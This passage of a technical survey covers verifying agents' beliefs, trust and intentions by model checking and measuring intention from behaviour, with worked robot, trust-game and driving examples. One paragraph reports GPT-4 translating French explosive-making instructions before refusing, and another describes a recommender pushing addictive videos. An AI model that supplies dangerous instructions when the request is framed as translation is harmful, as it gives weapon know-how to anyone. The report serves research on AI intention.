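In one example, a robot at position 0 looks for coffee at position 2. It believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one unit east, it moves one unit or none, with equal probability. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 one unit away, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect. The program has the robot sense whenever it is too unsure of its position, move otherwise, and stop once it is certain it has reached the coffee.

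Liu and Lakemeyer want to check, among other properties, whether the robot becomes certain within two steps with a probability above 0.05. We can work this out from their definitions if we count each action as a step. The robot first moves, because it is confident enough to do so. Its belief then assigns probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to positions 0, 1 and 2, so it uses the sensor. Its actual position is 1 with probability 0.5, and there the sensor reports coffee with probability 0.1. At position 0, the sensor never reports coffee. The robot therefore becomes certain with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is not above the threshold.

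In all these cases the robot is wrong, because it can't have reached position 2 after a single move. It stops one unit short of the coffee. Proving that the robot will believe it has succeeded therefore doesn't prove that it will succeed, and an engineer has to decide which of the two to check.

### Three decidable fragments

Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of their problem that an algorithm can solve. All three limit what one can express, and two also limit which systems one can check.

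| Fragment | Complexity | A property it can express | A property it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL*) | between PSPACE and exponential time | After the next move, Alice's trust in Bob will be at least 0.5 with probability 0.9 or more. | Alice will eventually trust Bob. |
| Long-run (PRTL₁*) | PSPACE-complete | On every path on which Bob shares, Alice eventually becomes certain that he is an investor. | The probability that Alice eventually becomes certain of this is at least 0.9. |
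| Certainty (PQRTL₁*) | polynomial time | If Bob is permanently an investor, Alice eventually becomes certain of it with probability 0.9 or more. | If Bob is permanently an investor, Alice eventually becomes 95 percent sure of it. |

**The bounded fragment** excludes "until", "always" and therefore "eventually". It allows "in the next state" only directly after a probability operator or a path quantifier, and limits how deeply beliefs and trust can nest. The truth of a formula therefore depends on only a fixed number of future steps, so the agents' relevant memories also have a fixed length. The algorithm adds everything each agent has observed to the state, which lets it evaluate beliefs state by state and label the states as in ordinary PCTL. The fragment can also include "until" with a deadline, such as "within five steps".

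Storing the observations greatly increases the number of states. The trust game with one goal per player has 40 states. Between them, the players observe the whole state, so their joint observation also has 40 possible values, plus a blank for steps that haven't happened yet. Looking three steps ahead allows up to 40 × 41³, or about 2.8 million, extended states, and looking six steps ahead allows up to about 190 billion. Most of these combinations can never occur, but the growth is exponential in the number of steps.

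The proof that this fragment is PSPACE-hard uses intentions to represent a logical formula, such as "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true", as a game. One agent chooses x by changing its intention, and the other then chooses y the same way. Chance then picks one part of the formula, and the second agent has to show that it is true. Determining whether the second agent can always succeed is as hard as evaluating such formulas, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

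**The long-run fragment** allows "until" and "always" but only a fixed number of belief and trust operators, all for the same agent. These operators can't be nested or appear inside a probability operator. Along any path, whether a belief condition holds must also depend only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how likely it thinks they are. Conditions about certainty always meet this requirement. Bob's condition for sharing doesn't, because in a repeated game, one more investment by Alice can raise his belief that she is active above his threshold without changing which states he considers possible.

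**The certainty fragment** can only express that, whenever ψ is true, the probability that the agent eventually becomes certain of ψ (or completely trusts another agent to achieve it) is at least or at most a given value. Once ψ is true, it must also stay true. The algorithm runs two copies of the system that produce the same observations, with the second copy avoiding states in which ψ is true. It then looks for situations in which both copies produce every sequence of observations with the same probability, so the agent could never tell them apart. Comparing two probabilistic automata this way takes polynomial time, even though the emptiness problem for a single one is undecidable.

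This algorithm apparently counts a belief as certain even if it only approaches certainty. If Alice is active and keeps investing, Bob's belief that she is active approaches 1 but doesn't reach it after any finite number of investments. The two copies would produce investments at different rates, so the algorithm's result would be that he becomes certain, but under the definition of the belief operator he doesn't.

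Only the bounded fragment can handle intentions that depend on beliefs. The long-run fragment requires every guard, the condition for adopting an intention, to be trivially true. Under Huang and colleagues' formula for forming intentions, Bob would then choose each legal intention with equal probability, whatever he believed about Alice. The certainty fragment also skips the step that derives intentions from guards. So none of the three covers the most natural question about the repeated trust game, which is whether Alice and Bob will eventually settle into cooperation if each responds to what they learn about the other.

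Huang and colleagues planned to build a model checker next, starting with the bounded fragment because the restrictions on the other two fragments make them less practical. They also suggested letting old memories fade, which would be more realistic and could make verification decidable. For example, if Bob remembered only Alice's last three moves, he would have at most eight different memories of a long game, and so at most eight beliefs about her.

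### Verifying agent programs

BDI programs avoid the problem of infinitely many beliefs if they store beliefs as simple facts instead of probabilities. A delivery robot might store the beliefs that it is at location 6 and that its battery is charged. If the program can store only finitely many combinations of beliefs and goals, a computer can in principle explore all of them.

One way to verify an agent program is to run the program itself. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a method based on Java PathFinder, a tool that explores every possible execution of a Java program. The engineer doesn't have to write a separate model, which might differ from the program, but the method is slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a comparison in which the agent version of Java PathFinder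 took nine hours to check a property that the conventional model checker SPIN checked in 65 seconds.

Part of the reason is that the tool explores the whole program again for every property. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore translated the output of the agent model checker into input for SPIN or PRISM. PRISM also let them check probabilistic properties. According to Yang and Holvoet, PRISM was much faster than the agent model checker, but the case studies were simple, and the largest had only 408 states.

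Yang and Holvoet's own language, vGOAL, uses a similar route. A state consists of each agent's beliefs and the goal it is currently pursuing. There is no separate entry for an intention, because the program works out its next action from the beliefs and the goal each time. Verification has three stages:

1. The program's interpreter generates every state that the agents can reach, along with the transitions between them.
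2. A translator assigns a probability to each transition, which gives a Markov chain.
3. Storm checks PCTL formulas on the chain.

Yang and Holvoet's case study is a real logistics system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The robots compete for permission to enter locations, and a fourth agent manages these permissions. Actions can fail. For example, a robot that fails to dock can recover, but a failure of its moving base crashes the system. The experiments ran on a 2020 laptop.

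| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the chain | Time to check it in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, all from the same station | 1,799 | 89 seconds | 7 seconds |
| two, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 minutes | 62 seconds |
| three, each robot using one station | 22,652 | 1.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| three, each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 6.9 hours | 36 minutes |

Running the agents' decision-making to build the chain takes more time than checking the chain. From the smallest case to the largest, the number of states grows 25-fold, but the building time grows 280-fold.

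To find errors faster, Yang and Holvoet split the largest case into eleven smaller ones. In three of these, a single robot works through its deliveries alone, and in the other eight, all three robots have one delivery each. Checking the smaller cases with a non-probabilistic model checker took 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full case. Any error found this way is an error in the full system, but an error that occurs only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first could escape all eleven checks.

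### Probabilities that don't matter, and some that do

Yang and Holvoet checked two properties with Storm: that the robots have a positive probability of finishing without any errors, and that with probability 1, their batteries and locations are always safe. In a finite chain, both properties depend only on which transitions are possible, so changing a transition's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 would not affect either result. The case study therefore shows that one can build a large Markov chain from an agent program, but it doesn't report how likely the robots are to succeed.

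Such a figure would depend heavily on how the translator assigns probabilities. For each transition, the translator multiplies the probabilities the programmer specified for the actions, using 1 where none is specified. It then rescales the results in each state so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the program allows a robot either to move, which works with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, or to charge, which has no specified probability. The three values are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which add up to 2, so rescaling gives 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The chain now implies that the robot tosses a fair coin between moving and charging, although nothing in the program says so. A Markov decision process would leave the choice open and give a range for the probability of success. (The published algorithm also never resets the running total between states, so a literal implementation would get most of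 the probabilities wrong.)

Even when all the probabilities are intentional, the accuracy of the result depends on how well they were estimated. In the chain at the start of this section, Alice gets her money with probability 0.8 if Bob intends to share. If his daily chance of abandoning that intention were 0.3 instead of 0.2, and his chance of paying stayed the same, the result would fall to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. If Alice required at least 0.75, this change would reverse her decision. The model checker would solve either set of equations correctly, but its output would not show which set describes Bob.

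### Decisions and their consequences

Dennis and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities by verifying less. They prove only that the agent never *believes* that something bad happens, not that nothing bad ever happens. The agent therefore never deliberately chooses an option it considers unsafe, which they consider the most crucial thing to verify about an autonomous system's decisions. A full model of the real world would contain many assumptions that users couldn't see.

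The method lets the agent receive any combination of perceptions at any time. With ten yes-or-no perceptions, this means up to 1,024 combinations at each step, many of which would never occur in reality. But the result holds however the world behaves, and an engineer can then add explicit assumptions about the world. For example, we might prove that a warehouse robot never enters a location it believes to be occupied. To conclude that it never collides with another robot, we would also have to assume that its beliefs about occupied locations are always correct and that it moves only where it intends to.

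Dennis and colleagues also check one agent at a time and combine the results by logical deduction. The three warehouse robots have 142, 125 and 142 states when each works alone, a total of 409 instead of 45,743. But this requires a separate proof that the robots' individual behaviour is enough to prevent problems such as two of them waiting forever for each other to move.

The approaches differ most in where the agent's decision rule comes from:

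| | Decision rule | Environment | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | the modeller's description of a person or robot | specified probabilities | how likely an outcome, belief or level of trust is in the model |
| Dennis and colleagues | the program itself | any combination of perceptions | that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe |
| Yang and Holvoet | the program's interpreter | specified outcomes of each action | that the specified robots stay safe or can finish |

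We can inspect a program's decision rule, but we have to hypothesize a person's, and model checking only works out the consequences of that hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' framework is meant for systems that contain both programs and people, so a result about a human and a robot can be no more certain than the description of the human.

### Learned components

Many robots use machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini's paper is about adding learned components to BDI agents. What one can still verify depends on what the learned component does.

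Suppose a neural network looks at camera images and reports whether a location is free. Dennis and colleagues' method still works, because it allows for any report at any time. It establishes how the robot acts on the network's reports, but not how often they are wrong. We would need the network's error rate and how its errors are related to calculate the probability of a collision. If the network is wrong one time in a hundred and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in ten reports is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If all its errors on a given day have the same cause, such as glare from a window, the probability could be close to 1 percent.

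Verification is harder if the network chooses the robot's plan. A network with fixed parameters can satisfy the deterministic behaviour assumption, as long as it doesn't randomise and the global state contains all its inputs. The model checker can run the network in every state if the inputs are a short list of stored beliefs, but not if they are camera images, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible values.

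One way around this is to ignore how the network selects plans and check every plan the program allows. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this means checking all the robot's legal intentions instead of only its possible ones. If the robot is safe under all of them, it is safe whatever the network has learned. But the method may reject a robot that is safe in practice, because it includes dangerous plans that the network would never select.

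If a robot keeps learning after deployment, each update can change which intention it forms in a given situation, so a probability calculated from its old behaviour may no longer be correct. A proof that covers every legal plan still holds, as long as the update doesn't change which plans are legal.

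## Defining intention from behaviour instead of storing it

A neural network that chooses a robot's actions usually does not store intentions explicitly. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such agents with BDI programs, whose intentions can be read directly from the code. Its method is meant to establish, after an accident, whether an agent acted as if it intended the harm, since the manufacturer might then deserve stricter treatment than for negligence. The method compares what the agent did with what it could have done, instead of looking for an intention inside it.

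### How much of its influence an agent uses

Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the situation as a Markov decision process in which the agent is the only decision-maker, so other agents' behaviour counts as chance. The agent's policy π assigns one action to each state. An intention is a set of states that the agent is committed to reaching.

An agent with perfect knowledge would reach these states with the highest possible probability. Real agents often fall short. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a thesis that revises some of the definitions, gives three reasons: training may have stopped too early, the agent may have other goals, or its model of the world may be inaccurate. The method therefore measures how close the agent comes. For each state s, a model checker computes three probabilities of reaching the goal: the lowest that any policy achieves, P_min(s), the highest,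 P_max(s), and the one under the agent's own policy, P_π(s). They give two measures:

- The *scope of agency* is σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s).
- The *intention quotient* is ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s)).

The quotient is 1 if the agent does all it can to reach the goal and 0 if it does all it can to avoid it. The scope is how much the agent's choices can affect whether it reaches the goal.

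For a sequence of states τ, the scope σ(τ) is the average of the individual scopes. The quotient ρ(τ) is an average weighted by scope, so states where the agent could change little also count for little. The weights cancel the denominators, which leaves

ρ(τ) = Σ (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / Σ (P_max(s) − P_min(s)).

The analyst then sets thresholds. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5 to draw any conclusion. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counts as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of its absence. The thesis calls these values arbitrary and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in a civil one. The analyst can also exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison, such as driving so slowly that no accident could happen.

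### A letter that goes missing

Suppose Bob owes Alice 20 dollars. He can hand her the money, post it, or keep it. Handing it over goes wrong 10 percent of the time, and posted letters go missing 30 percent of the time. If a letter goes missing, he can report it, which recovers the money 10 percent of the time. Bob posted the money, the letter went missing, and he didn't report it. Did he intend Alice to lose her money?

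| State | P_min | P_π | P_max | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has not acted yet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| The letter is missing | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The money is lost for good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The quotient for the whole sequence is (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.3. Without the weights, the two quotients would average 0.61, because Bob's failure to report would count as much as his decision to post the money. The average scope is 1/3. The quotient of 0.3 and the average scope are both inconclusive under the thresholds above.

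The scope depends on where the analyst ends the sequence. The last state lowers the average, even though nobody can do anything once the money is lost. Without that state, the scope would be 0.5, which is just enough.

When the result is inconclusive, the method adds similar scenarios. Suppose that, in a new scenario, reporting a lost letter recovers the money nine times in ten. Two versions of Bob who behave identically in the original scenario may act differently in this one. A Bob who would report the loss has a quotient of 0 in the new scenario, because posting and reporting is the safest option. A Bob who still wouldn't bother has a quotient of 0.63. Averaging both scenarios gives the Bob who would report the loss a quotient of 0.15 and a scope of 0.48, so the method would generate at least one more scenario.

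An expert can propose the scenarios, or a program can generate them by varying background conditions within set ranges or by searching for sequences close to the original under some measure of distance. Each sequence must be physically possible and still end in the event under investigation. The agent's own policy doesn't have to produce the sequence, so the analyst may be judging a careful driver by what it would do in situations it would never get into.

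### A collision at a crossing

In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The model has about 120,000 states. At each step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts, and the pedestrian moves at random but is more likely to use the crossing and avoid the car. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

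In the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18. The car acted almost as if it wanted the collision, but it could hardly have changed the outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore added scenarios, five at a time, varying how slippery the road was and where, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck was there.

| Scenarios, including the original | Quotient | Scope |
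|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both numbers reached their thresholds, after about five minutes of computation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared this driver with two others. The thesis explains how each was meant to behave:

| Driver | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
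| hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | of intention |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | of no intention |

The results match the designs. As the thesis acknowledges, this illustrates the method, and validating it would require comparing its results with people's judgements. The published collision formula contains a slip. It counts a collision whenever the car and pedestrian are within five metres along *either* axis of the map, so a car 50 metres down the road could count. It should presumably require both.

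Another weakness is that the procedure stops as soon as both numbers pass their thresholds. This makes no difference for these three drivers, but each new batch would give a driver whose long-run quotient was 0.74 another chance to exceed 0.75.

Cano Córdoba interprets a quotient in the middle of the range as a sign of negligence or recklessness. However, an agent that doesn't care about an event can have any quotient for it, depending on what its other aims lead it to do. The dental patient from the discussion of BDI logics is an extreme case. She could avoid all pain by staying at home, but she goes to the dentist, where pain is certain. Her quotient and scope for pain are both 1, which by this measure is the strongest possible evidence that she intends it. To correct this, the analyst would have to think of adding a scenario in which she could choose a painless filling.

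### Guaranteeing the outcome

The patient doesn't intend the pain because it plays no part in her reasons for going. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

They use causal models, in which variables represent events and equations specify how each variable depends on others. The agent has a utility function and a probability distribution over the causal models and background conditions it considers possible. An agent that does a *intends to affect* a set of variables O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

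1. The expected utility of a is no higher than that of some alternative a′, if the variables in O′ keep the values they would have had under a.
2. No smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

The alternatives come from a *reference set* that the analyst chooses. To intend a particular value of O, the agent must also consider that value a possible result of a, and no other possible value may have higher expected utility.

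Suppose the patient values a filled tooth at 10, pain at −4 and the trouble of the visit at −1. Going to the dentist is worth 5 to her, and staying at home is worth 0.

| What we guarantee | Value of staying at home | Would she still go? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| that her tooth gets filled, which still hurts | 6 | no | yes |
| that she is in pain | −4 | yes | no |

Guaranteeing both would also keep her at home, but the second condition excludes the pair because the filling alone is enough. She therefore intends the filling and not the pain, however certain she is that the two go together. Rao and Georgeff's logic only *permits* this combination, whereas here it follows from her values, which the analyst has to know.

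The result also depends on the reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs with the same salary, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway. Both answers seem reasonable, but the first is about why he took a job at all and the second is about why he chose this one.

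Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on which variables the model uses. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, the agent intends his death.

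Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep intention separate from blameworthiness. If we ignore what the agent would have to give up to act differently, their degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is the outcome's probability under the agent's action minus its lowest probability under any alternative. This corresponds to P_π − P_min, the numerator of the intention quotient. If Bob posts the letter, his degree of blameworthiness for the lost money would be 0.2. The probabilities need not come from the agent's own beliefs. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he didn't read the warnings doesn't intend the harm, but we can assess his blame using the probabilities he should have known.

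### Luck, and agents that are indifferent

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which requires an intended outcome to be the best possible one. In their example, a recommender program shows a user addictive videos to increase viewing time. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which produces the most viewing time, but the program can't cause this. Under the definition, the program nevertheless intends the viewing time that comes from the user falling asleep, and doesn't intend the viewing time that its videos cause.

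Ward and colleagues therefore ask what the agent intends in each *setting*, meaning each combination of values for all the chance factors. Under their definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if the following conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. For the variables in O, these sets include e.
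2. For some alternative policy π′ in the reference set, E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with each variable in Y fixed, in its own settings, at its value under π].
3. No smaller Y, and no smaller sets of settings, satisfy the second condition.

U is the agent's total utility, and the model represents the agent's beliefs. The third condition excludes lucky outcomes. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive but a submarine goes there anyway, fixing that outcome changes nothing, so the minimal set of settings leaves that case out. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model.

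Both causal definitions have trouble with indifferent agents. If an alternative is already as good as what the agent does, the first inequality holds with nothing fixed. The smallest suitable set is then empty, so the agent intends nothing. In Ward and colleagues' own example, the recommender has two equally good policies, showing addictive videos or showing what the user likes. If the reference set includes the second policy, the recommender doesn't intend the user to watch when it follows the first. Someone who knowingly chooses the worse option also intends nothing under these definitions. The intention quotient doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on what the agent prefers.

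### Comparing the verdicts on hard cases

In a model that stores intentions, such as Huang and colleagues', we can look up an agent's intention. The table compares this approach with the other two.

| Case | Stored intention | Intention quotient | Causal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob posts the money to Alice's old address by mistake | *share* | 0 for paying her | he intends to pay her |
| A surgeon attempts a risky operation and the patient dies | *operate* | 1 for survival, but with little scope | not death; survival depends on the definition |
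| Louis runs over his uncle by accident on the way to murder him | *murder* | high for the uncle's death | he did not intend this death |
| Bob shares the money for two reasons | *share* | 1 for both results | one or both, depending on the model |

If Bob mistakenly posts Alice's money to her old address, where every letter goes missing, the result is as bad for her as if he had kept it. The quotient is therefore evidence that he intended her to lose it. The causal definitions avoid this result because they use Bob's beliefs. Cano Córdoba discusses a similar case, in which a car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and so appears to speed on purpose in slow areas. He accepts this as a limit of the method but considers the result useful, because for other road users the faulty car is equivalent to one that speeds deliberately. This position is reasonable for deciding whether to take the car off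 the road, but not for determining what it was trying to do.

Suppose the patient has a 10 percent chance of surviving with the operation and none without it. The surgeon does everything possible to save him, but he dies. The scope is only 0.1, too low for a conclusion. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the surgeon intends survival, although they remark that "hopes" is the more natural word when success is unlikely. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the surgeon intentionally causes survival only in the settings where the patient lives. In the actual setting, the patient dies with or without the operation, so the surgeon intentionally causes nothing, and we can describe the attempt only by referring to settings that didn't occur.

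In a case philosophers have long discussed, Louis plans to murder his uncle, but gets so agitated about the plan that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, not knowing that it is his uncle. The stored entry correctly records that Louis intends to murder his uncle, but the state doesn't show that he killed him by accident rather than by carrying out the plan. The quotient has the same limitation, because the uncle was likely to die under Louis's policy all along. The causal definitions don't count the death as intended, because Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was and would rather not have hit anyone.

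The approaches partly concern different notions of intention. Cano Córdoba recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between intending to do something in the future, acting with a certain intention, and doing something intentionally. Louis had an intention for the future, but he wasn't acting with that intention when he ran the pedestrian over. A stored entry best suits the first notion, while Ward and colleagues define the second.

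Suppose Bob shares the money both because he wants Alice to have her 20 dollars and because he wants her trust, and he values each result as much as 30 dollars for himself. Sharing is worth 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 to him, and keeping the money is worth 40. If one of the two results were guaranteed even if he kept the money, keeping it would be worth 70 and he would still share. If both were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 100 and he wouldn't share. The minimal set of results whose guarantee changes his choice therefore contains both, so he intends both. This is why the definitions allow O to be part of a larger set.

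This calculation assumes that Alice trusts Bob because she sees him share. If she instead trusts him because she has been paid, guaranteeing the payment also guarantees her trust. Fixing only the payment then makes keeping the money worth 100, so the minimal set no longer includes trust. Under the definition, Bob doesn't intend to gain her trust, even though it is half of his reason for sharing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem for a student who studies for good grades and for the job they lead to. They solve it by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of the grades from their effect on the job. This works, but the analyst has to know in advance that the job is one of her reasons.

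The stored entry is *share* regardless of Bob's reasons. The quotient is 1 for payment and trust, but also for Bob ending up with only 20 dollars, which he doesn't want.

### Testing the condition without knowing the agent's utilities

For most machines, nobody knows the beliefs and utilities that the causal definitions require. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that replaces the comparison of utilities with an observable test of whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every change to its environment and switches policies only for a strict gain.

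Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did change its route. Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for medical help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

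A prompt that guarantees an outcome can also change behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of it may have led it to give more weight to harmlessness.

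The behavioural definition can also attribute the wrong intentions to incompetent agents. When Bob posts money to Alice's old address, she isn't paid. If we guaranteed that result and told Bob that no letter could reach her, he would stop posting money. Because his behaviour would change, the definition implies that he intended her not to be paid. The theorem doesn't cover this case because Bob isn't acting optimally, but an investigator who sees only his behaviour may not know that he isn't.

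### When the physical state does not settle the action

In the simplest cases, the stored intention and the quotient agree. After Alice invests, Bob's quotient for sharing is 1 if his entry is *share* and 0 if it is *keep*. Alice's quotient for investing is 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which of her two mixed strategies she uses. The passive Alice's quotient of 0.3 lies between the thresholds, so there would not be enough evidence about her intention, even though investing is entirely up to her.

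However, we had to know Bob's entry to calculate his quotient, because the physical state doesn't determine what he does. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow policies with memory, which take more computation as the number of memory values grows. Using this option for Bob puts his intention back into the state. Without it, an analyst who considers both entries equally likely gets a quotient of 0.5, which is the same as for a Bob who tosses a coin and nearly the same as for the driver who ignored the pedestrian.

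In a repeated game, a committed Bob does the same thing every round and the coin-tosser doesn't, so persistence would distinguish them. Cano Córdoba proposes a definition of commitment for this purpose, inspired by Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed along a sequence if, from some point on, its quotient stays high in every state where the goal is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. But that point can be the last state. If the goal is achieved in that state, it is certain there, so the condition is trivially true. Every agent, including the cautious driver in the collision, therefore counts as committed to whatever eventually happened. The analyst could avoid this by fixing the starting point in advance.

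## Whether a model with goal variables represents an agent

Huang and colleagues' model has an entry named "intention", and the probabilities of Bob's actions depend on it. A critic could object that the model is an ordinary Markov chain with suggestive names. The objection is partly right, and answering it requires an account of what makes a system an agent.

### The relabelling argument

The objection has three premises:

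1. The initial state and the transition probabilities determine everything a Markov chain does.
2. If we swap the names "share" and "keep" for Bob's intentions throughout the model, all these probabilities stay the same.
3. Two models that differ only in their names can't differ in whether they contain an intention.

The name "share" therefore does not make Bob's entry an intention to share. After the swap, Bob shares the money whenever his entry is "keep", and an active Alice still has a 0.9 chance of ending up with 20 dollars in that state. A model checker would also return the same results if we made the same swap in the formulas.

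The third premise is the easiest to challenge. A modeller can stipulate that an entry stands for a real person's intention, just as a mapmaker can choose the letter H to stand for a hospital. But this only settles what the entry refers to. A map marked with an H may still omit everything that distinguishes a hospital from a hotel, and the model may likewise omit whatever distinguishes an intention from any other hidden variable.

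The argument doesn't show that Bob's entry is not an intention, only that the reason can't be its name.

### What the entry does

The usual reply is that an entry counts as an intention because of its functional role, meaning its causes and effects. An intention drives action and responds to what the agent believes and wants. Renaming an entry does not change its role, so someone who gives this reply can accept all three premises.

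A variable that determines a system's actions is not necessarily an intention. In an earlier version of the repeated game, Bob's intention switched from sharing to keeping with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.2. The same Markov chain describes a town where dry weather turns wet with probability 0.1 and wet weather turns dry with probability 0.2. If a café there opens its terrace only on dry days, the weather determines whether the terrace is open, just as Bob's entry determines whether he shares, but the weather is not the café's intention.

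The version of Bob with a guard better represents an agent. As an investor, he intends to share if his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7, so his intention, unlike the weather, responds to a belief and depends on a goal.

However, a thermostat can pass the same test. Suppose its program has a variable "goal" with the value 20 degrees, a variable "belief" that stores the sensor reading, and a variable "intention" with the values "heat" and "off". The intention is "heat" if the belief is below the goal. The intention responds to the belief, depends on the goal and drives the heater. Bob's belief is more sophisticated, because he calculates it with Bayes' rule, but his guard also compares a value with a threshold.

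One can accept that the thermostat has a very simple kind of intention, or require intentions to play a richer role. For Bratman, intentions also lead an agent to work out means and rule out incompatible plans. Bob's entry does neither, because he has only one intention at a time and the modeller has already chosen the strategy for it. Several researchers have proposed formal criteria that make the richer role more precise, but most of these criteria define agents or goal-directed behaviour rather than intentions.

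### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*, in contrast to the *physical stance*, which predicts behaviour from physical laws and the system's composition. For example, Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola that a falling stone follows. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it takes that particular path.

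Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. A *device* description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it. An observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for each kind of description and updates it on the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

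Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions under consideration, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had one goal for each balloon. In the device descriptions, the next move depended on the last move and the contents of the cell in front. The table lists the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

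| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

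For the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The result for the wall-follower depends on the choice of goals. "Avoid walls" was not among them, so all the available agent descriptions were bad.

In another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device score was 64.5, compared with 92.1 for agents with a fixed goal and 30.3 for agents that could switch goals. An observer who assumed that goals never change would therefore have mistaken an agent for a device. This matters for Bob because his intentions can change between rounds.

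The method doesn't work for Bob's decision itself, because he has only two actions. Suppose he shares k times in n rounds. Suppose also that the device description is an unknown fixed probability of sharing, and that the two possible goals are that Alice gets paid and that she doesn't. With the uniform priors that Orseau and colleagues use, both M_d and M_g equal k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The probability that Bob is an agent is therefore 1/2 after any number of rounds, whatever he does.

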